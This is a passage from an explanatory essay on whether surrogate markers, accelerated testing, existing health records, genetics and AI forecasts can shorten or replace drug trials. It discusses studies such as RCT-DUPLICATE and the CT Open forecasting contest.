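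Viral load could stand in for survival in large part because HIV causes the disease, the drugs work by stopping the virus from multiplying, and the amount of virus in the blood shows within weeks whether they have succeeded. The timing was also lucky, because so many patients were dying in the early 1990s that researchers could link viral load to survival within a few years. Once combination treatment had made deaths rare, a trial that counted deaths would hardly have been feasible, but by then such a trial was no longer needed for each new drug.

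The success doesn't transfer automatically to other infections. *Clinical trial simulation of antiviral drugs* notes that researchers must first establish a viral measurement as a surrogate, and the right one depends on how the virus behaves. For HIV they use suppression of the virus in the blood, and for COVID-19 the speed at which patients clear it. Viral load also doesn't measure a drug's other effects. Fialuridine lowered the amount of hepatitis B virus in patients' blood while destroying their livers. Most early HIV approvals rested on safety data from at least 400 to 500 people over about six months. By the rule of three, a study of 500 people could easily miss a harm that affects fewer than 1 in 170, and six months of follow-up would miss any harm that takes a year to appear.

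### Cancer drugs approved early

In 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, the FDA created accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict benefit. This standard is much weaker than validation. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. Cancer drugs received more than 80% of these approvals between 2010 and 2020.

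Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, followed all 166 cancer approvals of this kind from 1992 to 2022, counting each use of a drug separately. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 to full approval, 30 had left the market and 34 were still pending. The original evidence for those 102 approvals usually came from a trial of about 140 patients with no control group, in which researchers counted how many tumours shrank. Only 34 of the 102 confirmatory trials showed longer survival. Thirty-five of the trials reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement.

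*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) examined 90 approvals from 2012 to 2020, allowing at least four years for survival results. Trials had shown longer survival for 27 and had found no such benefit for 30. The effect on survival was unknown for the other 33, in some cases because the trials had no control group or too few patients had died. Of the 51 uses that the FDA had fully approved by then, 25 had a proven survival benefit. For the other 26, the agency had again accepted a surrogate. A study by Ian Liu and others, summarised by the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2024), used a broader definition of benefit. It found that 43% of 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017 had shown a clinical benefit after more than five years, although the FDA had converted 63% to full approval.

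A drug with no proven survival benefit may still be useful. Many trials let patients in the control group switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which is kind to the patients but can hide a real difference in survival. Some drugs also delay symptoms without lengthening life. And a few early approvals did a lot of good. Naci and colleagues estimate that 179,000 older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme, gained about 76,000 years of life from getting these drugs early, an average of five months each. Three of the 90 approvals, all for melanoma or lung cancer, account for more than two-thirds of the total. About 30,000 of the patients took a drug for a use that the company later withdrew.

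*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable account. It uses records from ordinary practice and reports that most of the drugs studied had better outcomes than existing treatments. Three of the four authors work for Genentech, a maker of cancer drugs. The larger problem is that the patients were not randomly assigned to treatments, which is also why the early studies of hormone therapy looked encouraging.

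Accelerated approval gets drugs to patients about three years sooner, but the long trial still has to happen, and patients take the drug while they wait for its result. Tibau and colleagues found that drugs that lengthened survival took a median of 2.2 years to reach full approval, against 3.7 years for the rest. Withdrawals take longer. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* reports 23 withdrawn uses whose first evidence came from trials without a control group, and which stayed on the market for an average of five years. Someone with a few months to live may reasonably accept that uncertainty, but it would be much harder to justify for a pill that healthy people take for decades.

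### Ageing clocks

A drug to slow ageing would be such a pill. Healthy 50-year-olds have roughly a 0.4% chance of dying in a year. A company would need about 630 deaths to detect a 20% cut in that risk, which means following 17,500 people for ten years. If the drug mainly delayed diseases that people get in their eighties, even this trial might show very little. Researchers therefore need a surrogate.

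The leading candidates are epigenetic clocks. Chemical tags called methyl groups attach to DNA at millions of sites, and the pattern changes over a person's life. A clock is a formula that estimates age or health from the pattern at selected sites. Scientists fitted the first clocks to people's ages in years, and later ones to the risk of death or to how fast people's health declines.

Epigenetic clocks predict who will die sooner. *Longitudinal changes in epigenetic clocks predict survival in the InCHIANTI cohort*, published in March 2026, followed 699 adults for up to 24 years. People whose clocks sped up had a higher risk of death, whatever their clock age at the start. Treatments can also change the readings. *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans*, also from 2026, combined 51 studies of drugs, diets, exercise and other treatments and calculated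 16 clocks for each. The clocks built to predict death or the pace of ageing responded most, and their results were largely consistent.

Neither finding shows that a treatment which slows a clock also lengthens life. Grey hair also predicts death, but dyeing it does not lengthen life. To validate a clock, researchers would need a set of randomised trials that measured both the clock and deaths or disease, and would then compare the treatment effects on each across trials. As of late 2026, nobody has shown for any clock that a treatment's effect on the reading predicts its effect on lifespan.

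Semaglutide comes closest to supplying a first data point. *Anti-Obesity Medications in Longevity and Aesthetic Medicine* reports that semaglutide slowed several clocks compared with placebo in a randomised trial, and the SELECT trial showed that it prevents heart attacks and strokes. But the clock results came from an exploratory analysis of people with HIV who had abnormal fat deposits, while SELECT enrolled people with heart disease. Even if the two groups had been the same, researchers could not fit a useful line to a single point.

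There is good reason to suspect that many effects on clocks are misleading. Clocks usually read DNA from blood, and *Natural-Product-Derived Antioxidants and DNA Methylation-Based Epigenetic Aging* warns that a treatment that reduces inflammation or changes the mix of immune cells may therefore shift the reading without slowing ageing elsewhere. *Physiological health Age (PhysAge)* cites a genetic study that looked for methylation sites with a causal role in health and lifespan, and found that no existing clock contained significantly more of these sites than expected by chance. Most clocks may therefore measure the results of ageing, which a drug could change without affecting the causes.

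Having many clocks to choose from is also a problem, because a company could pick the one with the most flattering result, just as it could with a trial's outcomes. *When to Trust Epigenetic Clocks* (2026) suggests trusting a result more if the technically reliable clocks respond, if those built to predict death or the pace of ageing respond, and if several clocks move in the same direction. These are sensible precautions against chance findings, but they don't help if all the clocks share the same flaw.

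The quickest way to add points to the plot may be to use long trials that have already recorded deaths. If researchers froze blood samples during such a trial, a laboratory could measure ageing clocks in them now, without a new wait. But most of the treatments in those trials were for particular diseases, and a drug that acted on ageing itself might work quite differently.

### Heating a component

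Engineers often have to predict failures that are years away, and for many components they can do it in months. They heat the parts so that they wear out faster, then convert the result to normal conditions. The usual conversion is the Arrhenius law, which chemists first used to describe how reactions speed up with temperature:

life at temperature T = A × e^(E/(kT))

T is the temperature in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant, and A and E depend on the component. E, the activation energy, measures how strongly heat speeds up the process that causes failure.

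ReliaSoft's *Arrhenius-Exponential Model* gives data for six parts. Two at 85 °C lasted an average of 2,461 hours, two at 100 °C lasted 1,697 hours, and two at 115 °C lasted 1,094 hours. The ratio between the hottest and coolest tests is 2.25, so:

E/k = ln(2.25) / (1/358 − 1/388) ≈ 3,760 kelvin

With that value, the law predicts about 1,610 hours at 100 °C, within 5% of the real average. For normal use at 35 °C, or 308 kelvin, the life should be longer than at 115 °C by a factor of:

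e^(3,760 × (1/308 − 1/388)) ≈ 12

The parts should therefore last about 13,500 hours, or a year and a half. The longest test took three and a half months.

Nobody tested a part at 35 °C, so the forecast depends on parts failing the same way there as in the oven. The standards organisation ASTM calls this assumption crucial. Suppose the parts also have a second fault that heat hardly affects, with an activation energy of 0.1 electronvolts, about a third of the first fault's. If the second fault would take 3,000 hours to break a part at 115 °C, the engineers never see it, because the first fault always breaks the part sooner. At 35 °C the second fault takes about 6,500 hours, so the parts fail after nine months, half the predicted life. Escobar and Meeker (2006) remark in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* that engineers justify such extrapolations with physical models "correctly or incorrectly".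 Drug companies use hot, humid cabinets to estimate how long their pills will keep, but they also store samples at ordinary temperatures to check the estimates.

To trust the method, engineers need to know what makes the part fail, how heat changes the speed of that process, and that nothing else will break the part first. They learn this by running many nearly identical parts until they break. A patient's body keeps its temperature steady, and a few degrees of fever bring new dangers. Even if ageing obeyed the Arrhenius law with the same activation energy as these parts, a permanent body temperature of 40 °C instead of 37 °C would speed it up by only about 12%. People also age through many processes, in different organs and at different rates, and no known treatment speeds them all up in proportion.

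Mice are the closest thing medicine has to an accelerated aging test, because they grow old in two or three years. But they often die of different diseases than people do, and nobody knows a rule for converting the extra months a drug gives a mouse into human years.

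## Can existing data replace a new trial?

Hospitals, insurers and laboratories have already recorded decades of what happened to people who took drugs. A reasoner who could read all those records, along with every medical paper, might find answers that would otherwise need a new trial.

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found a possible treatment for Raynaud's syndrome, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes constrict in the cold, by reading published articles. He collected 25 articles on how fish oil changes the blood, for example by making it flow more easily, and 34 on how similar changes might help people with Raynaud's. The two sets of articles did not cite each other, and nobody had published the conclusion that fish oil might help.

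Swanson called such findings "undiscovered public knowledge". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* describes his method. The searcher takes a disease and a possible treatment, lists the terms in the titles of articles about each, and looks for terms on both lists. Swanson also used this method to connect magnesium with migraine.

Researchers at Albany Medical College tested fish oil in 32 patients and published the full results in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). Patients took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, and the researchers timed how long they could stand the cold before an attack. After six weeks, the median time in the fish-oil group had risen from 31 to 46 minutes. The benefit appeared only in patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease. Five of the 11 such patients on fish oil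 stopped having attacks in the test, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. If fish oil did nothing and six of these 20 patients were going to stop having attacks anyway, at least five of the six would be in the fish-oil group by chance about 12% of the time.

Swanson's 1989 letter, *Verification of Results*, counted the fish oil trial as support for his method. The trial was fair support for a way of finding ideas, but weak evidence that fish oil treats Raynaud's. A 2025 review, *Cold responses and hormonal echoes*, cites the same trial and still says only that fish oil may reduce symptoms. *Rethinking Strategies for a Pharmaceutical Approach to Pain* (Frech, Frech and colleagues, 2025) reports that the FDA has not approved any treatment for Raynaud's.

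Swanson's method also produces far more ideas than anyone can test. In 2004, *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* described a program that ranked possible links to Raynaud's by how many intermediate terms they shared with it. Fish oil ranked 1,025th. Magnesium ranked higher for migraine, at 166th, but a researcher without Swanson's judgment would still have had to consider 165 other candidates first.

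Language models can judge whether a link makes biological sense instead of only counting shared terms. Google's Co-Scientist is a team of AI agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (2025), it suggested three types of existing drug for liver scarring, and two of them reduced scarring in laboratory tests. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (May 2026) reports that some of its suggestions for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, also worked on cells in a dish. Some of the credit belongs to the expert scientists who guided the system and chose which suggestions to test.

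These are good hit rates for ideas that took few resources to produce. But neither result comes from patients, and fialuridine also looked excellent in laboratory cells. Doctors already know a lot about the safety of an approved drug, so a company could probably skip much of phase 1. It would still have to find out whether the drug helps patients with liver scarring.

### Two stories for one table

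Health records may not answer that question reliably, even if enough people with liver disease already take the drug for some other reason. People who take a drug differ in other ways from people who do not, as the early studies of hormone therapy showed.

Suppose an insurer has records of 2,000 patients with the same disease, half of whom took a certain drug. After five years, 100 of those who took it have died, compared with 200 of those who did not. Perhaps the drug halves the risk of death, or perhaps it does nothing and doctors mostly gave it to fitter patients. The table shows how the second explanation could produce the same totals.

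| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Fit patients | 28 of 700 died (4%) | 8 of 200 died (4%) |
| Frail patients | 72 of 300 died (24%) | 192 of 800 died (24%) |
| All patients | 100 of 1,000 died (10%) | 200 of 1,000 died (20%) |

If the insurer did not record who was frail, its data contain only the bottom row, which fits both stories exactly. In a randomised trial, the two stories would lead to different results. Under the first, 10% of the treated group and 20% of the control group would die. Under the second, both groups would contain the same mix of fit and frail patients, and 15% of each would die. Even a harmful drug could produce the same bottom row, if it added two percentage points to everyone's risk and only 200 of the patients who took it were frail.

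Records of two billion patients would not help if the percentages stayed the same, because the data would still be equally likely under both explanations.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of cause and effect, writes the two quantities differently. P(death | drug) is the death rate among people who happened to take the drug, here 10%. P(death | do(drug)) is what the death rate would be if somebody gave everyone the drug. In 2022 Elias Bareinboim and colleagues published a proof that, for nearly every possible system of causes, observational probabilities like the first cannot determine all the effects of interventions, even if we know every one of those probabilities exactly.

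The theorem applies to data without any assumptions about what causes what. With the right assumptions, researchers can often calculate the effect. Suppose they had recorded frailty, and that nothing else affected both who took the drug and who died. They could then take the death rate within each group and weight it by the group's share of all 2,000 patients:

P(death | do(drug)) = 0.04 × 0.45 + 0.24 × 0.55 = 15%

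The same sum for patients without the drug also gives 15%, so the drug does nothing. Pearl and others have worked out general rules for deciding whether a set of assumptions is enough to determine a treatment's effect from existing data and, if it is, what to calculate. A capable reasoner could apply those rules perfectly and use everything doctors know to choose sensible assumptions. But the result still depends on the assumption that nothing else matters. Smoking, income or a doctor's private impression of the patient could all matter, and we can't rule them out from the table alone.

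### Repeating 32 trials from insurance records

Researchers can measure how much this matters in practice by analysing existing records as if they were running a particular trial, then comparing the answer with the real trial's result. A group at Harvard did this in a large project called RCT-DUPLICATE, which ran from 2017 to 2022. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the project's results for 32 drug trials, mostly in diabetes, heart disease, blood clots, bone disease and lung disease.

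The group used three American insurance claims databases, which record diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions. For each trial, the researchers looked for people who would have met its entry rules and had just started one of the two treatments. They used more than 100 recorded characteristics to estimate how likely each person was to get one treatment instead of the other, then paired people who had nearly the same likelihood but got different treatments. They publicly registered the plan for each analysis before looking at patients' outcomes.

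| | Correlation with trial results | Same conclusion on significance | Estimate within the trial's margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 trials | 0.82 | 75% | 66% |
| 16 closely matched designs | 0.93 | 94% | 88% |
| 16 loosely matched designs | 0.53 | 56% | 50% |

The pairing clearly made the estimate more accurate. In the LEADER trial, a diabetes drug reduced heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, with a hazard ratio of 0.87. A simple comparison of the insurance records gave 0.57, which would have overstated the reduction more than threefold. After pairing, the estimate was 0.82.

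But pairing did not always work. Another diabetes drug had no effect on cardiovascular events in its trial (hazard ratio 1.00), but the paired records suggested a 19% reduction. Patients aren't given placebos in ordinary practice, so the researchers compared the drug with a much cheaper class of drugs. They suspect that the patients on the newer drug were wealthier, a difference that claims data hardly record. If they are right, this is a real case of the second story in the table.

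In other cases, the trial and the database study measured slightly different things. A three-drug inhaler for chronic lung disease cut the risk of flare-ups by 15% in its trial, but appeared to raise it by 13% in the database study. Unlike patients in ordinary care, people in the trial had to stop their usual inhalers on the day they joined, which can itself set off flare-ups in the control group.

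Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, and their database versions, looked for the features that went with poor agreement. Three of them accounted for nearly all the disagreement beyond chance:

- patients started the drug in hospital, where insurance claims do not record it
- patients in the trial had to stop an existing treatment when they joined
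- the drug took a long time to work

Heyard and colleagues had only 29 pairs of studies and tried 1,024 combinations of features, so some combination was likely to fit well. Two of the four researchers had also led RCT-DUPLICATE. Still, each of the three features has a plausible explanation. Delay matters because patients in ordinary care often stop taking their pills, and the database studies mostly followed people only while they took the drug. An effect that appears in the third year is easy to miss if most people stop in the first. Existing records therefore tend to be least reliable for slow effects, where replacing a trial would save the most time.

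RCT-DUPLICATE was also a favourable test, because its leaders chose trials that insurance data seemed able to reproduce. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 106 such comparisons from 49 studies and found a correlation of only 0.58 between the database estimates and the trial results. The correlation rose to 0.83 for the 62 comparisons with closely matched designs. On average, the records and the trials gave almost the same answer, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. A doctor asking about one drug can't rely on that average, since the database estimate differed from the trial's by 20% or more in 41% of the comparisons.

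*Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* reached a similar conclusion in 2021, based on 29 earlier reviews of observational studies in general. Average results were close, but about 18% of the comparisons had statistically significant differences in opposite directions.

Another weakness of nearly all these tests is that the researchers already knew the trial's result. A group that gets the "wrong" answer may look for a mistake and try again, or never publish. RCT-DUPLICATE made two predictions before the trials reported, and both agreed with the results. But these were fairly easy tests, and one of the trials was so small that any hazard ratio between 0.59 and 2.79 would have counted as agreement. Wang, Tang and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 16 studies that used routine records and were published before the matching trials. Those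 studies substantially overstated how well the treatments prevented deaths.

Better reasoning about the same records can sometimes correct a wrong answer. A trial called IDEAL found that whether patients with failing kidneys started dialysis early or late made little difference to survival. Researchers in Sweden first analysed a national registry in the traditional way, measuring survival from the day dialysis starts, which leaves out patients who died while waiting to start. When they instead followed everyone from the same point in their illness, as a trial would, they got a hazard ratio of 0.96 to 0.97, in line with IDEAL. The traditional analysis had reversed the result. According to one survey, 57% of observational studies contain a similar timing error. An AI system that went through the published literature and redid these analyses properly could be very useful, and it would need no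 new data.

Existing data cannot replace the first trial of a new drug, because insurance records contain nothing about a molecule that nobody has taken. These records are most useful for drugs already on sale, when doctors want to know about a new use, a rare side effect or a group of patients that the trials left out.

### Genes as a natural experiment

Researchers can sometimes learn about a new drug's target, though not the drug itself, by studying people with an unusual version of the gene for that target. Each parent has two copies of most genes and passes one of them to each child at random, so comparing people with different versions of a gene is much like comparing the two groups in a randomised trial. This method is called Mendelian randomisation. If a gene variant lowers cholesterol and its carriers have fewer heart attacks, cholesterol is probably a cause of heart attacks, because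 diet and wealth can't have affected who inherited the variant.

The best-known success is PCSK9, a protein that limits how much LDL cholesterol the liver removes from the blood. In 2006 Jonathan Cohen, Helen Hobbs and colleagues reported that white Americans with a less active version of its gene had 15% less LDL cholesterol and 47% less coronary heart disease. Companies then developed drugs that block PCSK9. In 2017 a trial in about 27,500 people found that one of these drugs, evolocumab, also reduced cardiovascular events.

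The genetic data correctly predicted the direction of the effect, but not its size. Evolocumab lowered LDL cholesterol by about three times as much as the variant does. If each reduction as large as the variant's multiplied the risk by 0.53, three would multiply it by 0.53³, or about 0.15, an 85% cut. The trial found a 15% cut. People with the variant have had low cholesterol since birth, while the patients in the trial already had diseased arteries and took the drug for about two years. Researchers still needed the trial to find out how much the drug would help these patients in that time.

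Genetic data can also give researchers reason to avoid a target. In 2012 Benjamin Voight and colleagues used DNA samples and medical histories, without giving anyone an experimental pill, to study a gene variant that raises HDL cholesterol and does little else. If HDL protected the heart as much as population studies suggested, carriers should have had 13% fewer heart attacks. They had about as many as everyone else. This evidence came too late for torcetrapib, whose trial Pfizer had ended six years earlier.

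The method depends on the variant affecting the disease only through the quantity of interest. If a variant lowered cholesterol and also changed blood pressure, researchers who considered only cholesterol would be misled. Genetic evidence is also limited to the drug's target, so researchers cannot use it to learn what else a molecule does. Even perfect knowledge of the CETP gene would not have shown them that torcetrapib raises blood pressure.

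*Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) measured how much more often drugs succeed when genetic evidence supports their target. The study took 29,476 pairings of a drug target with a disease from a commercial database and checked whether independent genetic studies had linked the target's gene to that disease or a very similar one. Pairings with such support were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase 1 to approval as those without it, and 3.7 times as likely when the support came from inherited diseases caused by a single faulty gene. The advantage was largest in phases 2 and 3, where researchers test whether the drug works, and smallest in phase 1.

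Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026), in *ct-validation*, reproduced the figure of 2.6 with their own software. When they replaced the commercial data with pooled data from several public trial registries, the figure fell to 1.52. The fall is partly arithmetic, because 36% of the pairings in the pooled data counted as successes, instead of 14%, which leaves less room for a large ratio. A single, well-curated public source gave 2.92, so an advantage of two to three times seems about right.

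Even so, most drugs with genetic support fail. If about 6% of programmes without it win approval, about 16% of those with it do. Most genetic links also do not lead to a drug. Two large studies linked 645 more genes to type 2 diabetes, but drugs already on sale targeted only two of them.

Researchers also discovered most of the genetic support after the drug programmes had begun. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* points out that nobody yet knows how much it helps to use genetic evidence to choose targets from the start. Minikel and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of active programmes have genetic support, and that companies have tried only about 1% of the known gene–disease links. A good reasoner could use the untried links to choose better drugs to test, but would still have to test them.

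### Trials with fewer new patients

Existing data can also replace part of a trial, most obviously the control group. If hospitals have already recorded how hundreds of similar patients did on the standard treatment, a company could give its new drug to everyone it enrols and compare their results with those records. *Real‐World Data and Real‐World Evidence in Regulatory Decision Making*, a 2025 summary of an international report, says researchers increasingly do this for serious and rare diseases, where a randomised trial may be impossible or unethical. American regulations usually reserve such historical controls for special circumstances.

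The regulators have good reason to be careful. If the outside patients' blood-pressure readings are 2 millimetres of mercury too high because their clinics used a different machine, a useless pill will seem to lower pressure by 2 millimetres, two-thirds of the real pill's 3-millimetre effect. Enrolling more patients reduces chance errors but not this one, so a larger study makes researchers more confident in a wrong answer. One compromise is to randomise some patients to a small control group and add outside patients to it. If both kinds of control patient do equally well, researchers can rely more on the outside ones.

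A safer approach keeps the randomised control group and uses old data to predict how each patient would do without the drug. A model trained on past patients makes the prediction from facts recorded before treatment starts, such as age and blood tests. Researchers then compare how far patients in each group did better or worse than predicted. Much of the ordinary difference between patients disappears from the comparison, and Lehr's formula becomes:

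n ≈ 16 × (1 − r²) / d²

Here r is the correlation between the predictions and the real outcomes. For an effect size of 0.2, a trial needs 400 patients per group with no predictions, 300 if r is 0.5, and about 200 if r is 0.7. Because patients are still assigned to the drug at random, a bad model is wrong about both groups equally and does not bias the result. At worst, the trial needs as many patients as it would without predictions. In 2022 the European Medicines Agency accepted a version of this method from Unlearn, an American company, for outcomes on a continuous scale.

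Predictions reduce a trial's size much less when the outcome is a rare event. Suppose 2% of patients have a heart attack each year, and a model correctly assigns half of the patients a 1% risk and the other half a 3% risk. Doctors would find that useful, but r² is only about 0.005, so the trial could be only about half a percent smaller. Most people at high risk still have no heart attack that year, and the model cannot predict which of them will. If researchers enrolled only people at 3% risk, they would need about a third fewer patients to observe the same number of heart attacks, although the result would apply most directly to people at high risk.

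In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026) tested whether a language model could supply the predictions without any training on past patients. They used data from three finished studies, none of them medical. When they asked the model directly whether each of 1,003 people arrested on drug charges would reoffend, it answered no every time. So they had it compare people in pairs, asked which of the two was more likely to reoffend, and counted how often it picked each person.

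| Study | What the model predicted | Gain, as extra sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Free access to scientific papers | Citations after three years | Up to nearly 50% |
| Sentencing by different judges | Arrest within four years | None |
| A new algebra course | Score on an algebra test | 3% |

A gain of 50% means that a trial could reach the same precision with a third fewer participants. The model did best with the scientific papers because it could read their abstracts, while the original researchers had only four simple facts about each paper. In the algebra study, an earlier test already predicted students' scores well, so the model added little. For the people who had been arrested, it relied mainly on criminal history, which did not predict new arrests in that group.

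The model's training data might have included the papers' citation counts, which would make the best result misleading. Lowe and colleagues checked for signs of this and found none. For example, the model almost never identified papers from the journal *Science* as coming from there. This problem would not arise in a trial of a new drug, because the outcomes would not exist yet. Lowe and colleagues used gpt-4o-mini, a small and old model, so current ones might do better.

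Medical trials have plenty of text that ordinary statistics cannot use, such as doctors' notes and descriptions of scans, so the gain for the papers might carry over to some trials. A good place to try would be a trial of a painkiller or an antidepressant that has a score as its outcome and detailed notes on each patient. Enrolling fewer patients would make such a trial cheaper and recruitment quicker, but it would not shorten the follow-up.

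## How well can AI predict trial results?

If an AI system could predict a trial's result before the first patient joined, nobody would need to follow patients. Researchers can test whether AI can do this by collecting forecasts and comparing them with the results when the trials finish.

Doane (2025), in *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D*, used the registered descriptions of about 100,000 finished trials to estimate the chance of success, mainly for neuroscience. He scored his models by AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen successful trial above a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. His simpler statistical models scored 0.64, and a version built on BioBERT, a small language model trained on biomedical text, scored 0.74. For phase 2 trials, Wizwand's *Clinical Trial Outcome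 Prediction on Clinical Trials (Phase 2)* lists AUCs between 0.65 and 0.88 for earlier methods. These figures are hard to compare because each team used a different set of trials.

### Keeping the answers out of the test

If a language model was trained on much of the public internet, its training data may include the results of finished trials. Testing it only on trials whose official results appeared after its training data end does not rule this out, because companies often announce results in press releases, conference posters or investor reports and may take years to enter them in the trial registry.

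Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CT Open*, describe a public forecasting contest with a filter for such leaks. They start with a pool of randomised drug trials and a cutoff date, then go through four steps:

1. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 search the web for any result from before the cutoff. If either model finds one, the researchers drop the trial.
2. The same two models search for results from after the cutoff. If there are none, nobody can score a forecast, so the researchers drop the trial.
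3. GPT-5 rewrites the search in three different ways, and the researchers run each version through a separate search engine to look again for early results.
4. They search four databases of scientific papers for the trial's registration number. An early result at this step or the previous one also removes the trial.

The filter seems to work well. Wang and colleagues checked the remaining trials against Embase, a commercial database that includes conference abstracts, and found no early results. They also searched by hand for early results from 50 of the trials, spending two to four hours on some, and found nothing for 49. The lead investigator of the other trial had posted a blurry photograph on LinkedIn of a conference poster that appeared to show partial results, so the team removed that trial too.

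Each question in the contest concerns one outcome of one trial. About three-quarters ask whether patients on the drug did significantly better than patients on a placebo or another treatment. Most of the rest ask whether the trial met a particular endpoint. The Winter 2025 set has 605 questions about 314 trials with no public results before January 31, 2025. The Summer 2025 set has 857 questions about 240 trials, with a cutoff of August 31, 2025.

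### How the 2025 models did

Wang and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of real successes and the share of real failures that a forecaster gets right. Someone who predicts failure every time therefore scores 50%, however often trials fail. These are some of the scores on the Summer 2025 set:

| Method | Did the drug beat its comparator? | Did the trial meet its endpoint? |
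|---|---|---|
| Random forest (simple statistical model) | 61.6% | 66.5% |
| Small neural network | 67.6% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5 | 73.7% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.7% | 57.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with results of similar trials | 74.1% | 62.7% |
| o3-mini with web search | 74.0% | 62.8% |

The best language models scored about 74% on predicting whether a drug beat its comparator, six or seven points above the small neural network. Both simple methods did better than every language model at predicting whether a trial met its endpoint. The simple methods had learned from 7,292 older trials, using facts such as the phase and the number of patients. Scores for predicting whether a drug was better, worse or no different ranged from 21% to 93%, but the summer set had only about 50 questions of this kind.

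Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 80% on the winter endpoint questions. Its training data ran to August 2025 and could have included some of those results, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this helped. Memory probably doesn't fully explain the drop in its score, because GPT-5's score fell almost as far between the winter and summer questions, from 78% to 58%, and Wang and colleagues do not list GPT-5 as contaminated. The summer questions may have been harder.

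Much stronger models have come out since. The first live round of CT Open took forecasts until May 31, 2026. One set of scores was due in September and a second in December, but neither seems to be public yet, so it is unclear how much the newest models would improve on 74%.

### Animal studies made the forecasts worse

In preliminary tests, Wang and colleagues found that language models consistently predicted trial results less accurately when given evidence from animal and observational studies. The models did better when given the results of about 15 finished trials that resembled the one being predicted in the drug's action, the design, the outcome and the patients.

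This may be because nearly every drug that reaches patients has encouraging animal results. Suppose 95% of drugs that later succeed had such results, as did 90% of those that later fail. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so a good result in mice should hardly change a forecast. A model that gives mouse results much weight will be too optimistic. Finished trials are more informative because some of them failed.

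The gains from similar trials were usually small, and GPT-5's endpoint score fell slightly in the summer set. Some errors came from poor reasoning. One small model used the results of a trial called MARVEL to predict a similar trial, MIRACLE, but didn't account for MIRACLE enrolling a group that MARVEL had excluded. A more capable model should catch that difference. Web search also found some unused evidence, including a patient's blog about taking part in a similar trial, which helped with a forecast.

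A better reasoner might also learn more from the animal studies than these models did. But if the most useful evidence for predicting a trial's result comes from other trials, forecasts will tend to be least accurate for drugs that work in a new way, because few similar trials exist.

### Hiding the drug

A forecaster can do well while knowing almost nothing about the drug, because trials of the same disease often have similar response rates and a placebo is usually easier to beat than an established treatment. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (Koyun, 2026) measured how much this matters by asking for each forecast twice, once with the drug described and once with it hidden.

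The data came from 7,207 trials. In the main test, models had to predict the size of 878 differences between two groups, such as how many more patients in every hundred responded to the drug. Koyun compared each model with a forecaster who always predicts the average difference. Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model, removed 57% of that forecaster's squared error when it knew the drug and 46% when it did not. Knowing the drug therefore removed only about a fifth of the error that remained:

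1 − (1 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.46) ≈ 0.20

Random variation between patients limits how high this figure could go, but only to about 0.82. A statistical model trained on the registry did slightly worse when it could see the drug, so its apparent skill came entirely from other facts about the trial. (Some virtual-cell models have a similar weakness, since they score well by predicting almost no change.)

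Sonnet 5 did use what it knew about the drug. When Koyun swapped the labels of the two groups, the model's prediction reversed in 86% of the cases where it had predicted a clear difference. The one-fifth figure is also probably too low, because the rest of a trial's description reveals a good deal about the hidden drug. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, could guess the drug's class from that description 45% of the time.

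Sonnet 5's training data may include some of the results, since it extends past the test trials. Koyun could check for memorization only with Llama 3.1, an older model. On 217 comparisons from after Llama's training, identifying the drug did not measurably improve its predictions, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out a modest improvement.

Sonnet 5 was also overconfident. The range it gave with each forecast should have contained the true result 90% of the time but did so only 70% of the time. Koyun advises against using such forecasts to replace or shrink a trial's control group.

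### An audit of cancer-trial forecasts

Newer models' results look much better at first. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) asked four newer models whether each of 675 phase 3 cancer trials had run to completion or stopped early. Claude Opus 5.5 reached an AUC of 0.92.

Predicting whether a trial will finish is different from predicting whether the drug works. A trial can finish and show that the drug does nothing, or stop because the sponsor runs out of money. Lack of efficacy was the stated reason for only 16% of the 434 stopped trials in Fezzi's full dataset.

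Some of the high score came from updated enrolment figures in the registry. When a trial stops early, the registry replaces the planned number of patients with the number who actually joined. The median was 96 patients for stopped trials and 296 for completed ones, so a forecaster can partly infer the outcome from the updated figure. The ratio of actual to planned enrolment gave an AUC of 0.755 without any AI, while planned enrolment alone did not help. The simple methods in CT Open also used enrolment figures, so their scores may be too high as well if those figures included updated ones.

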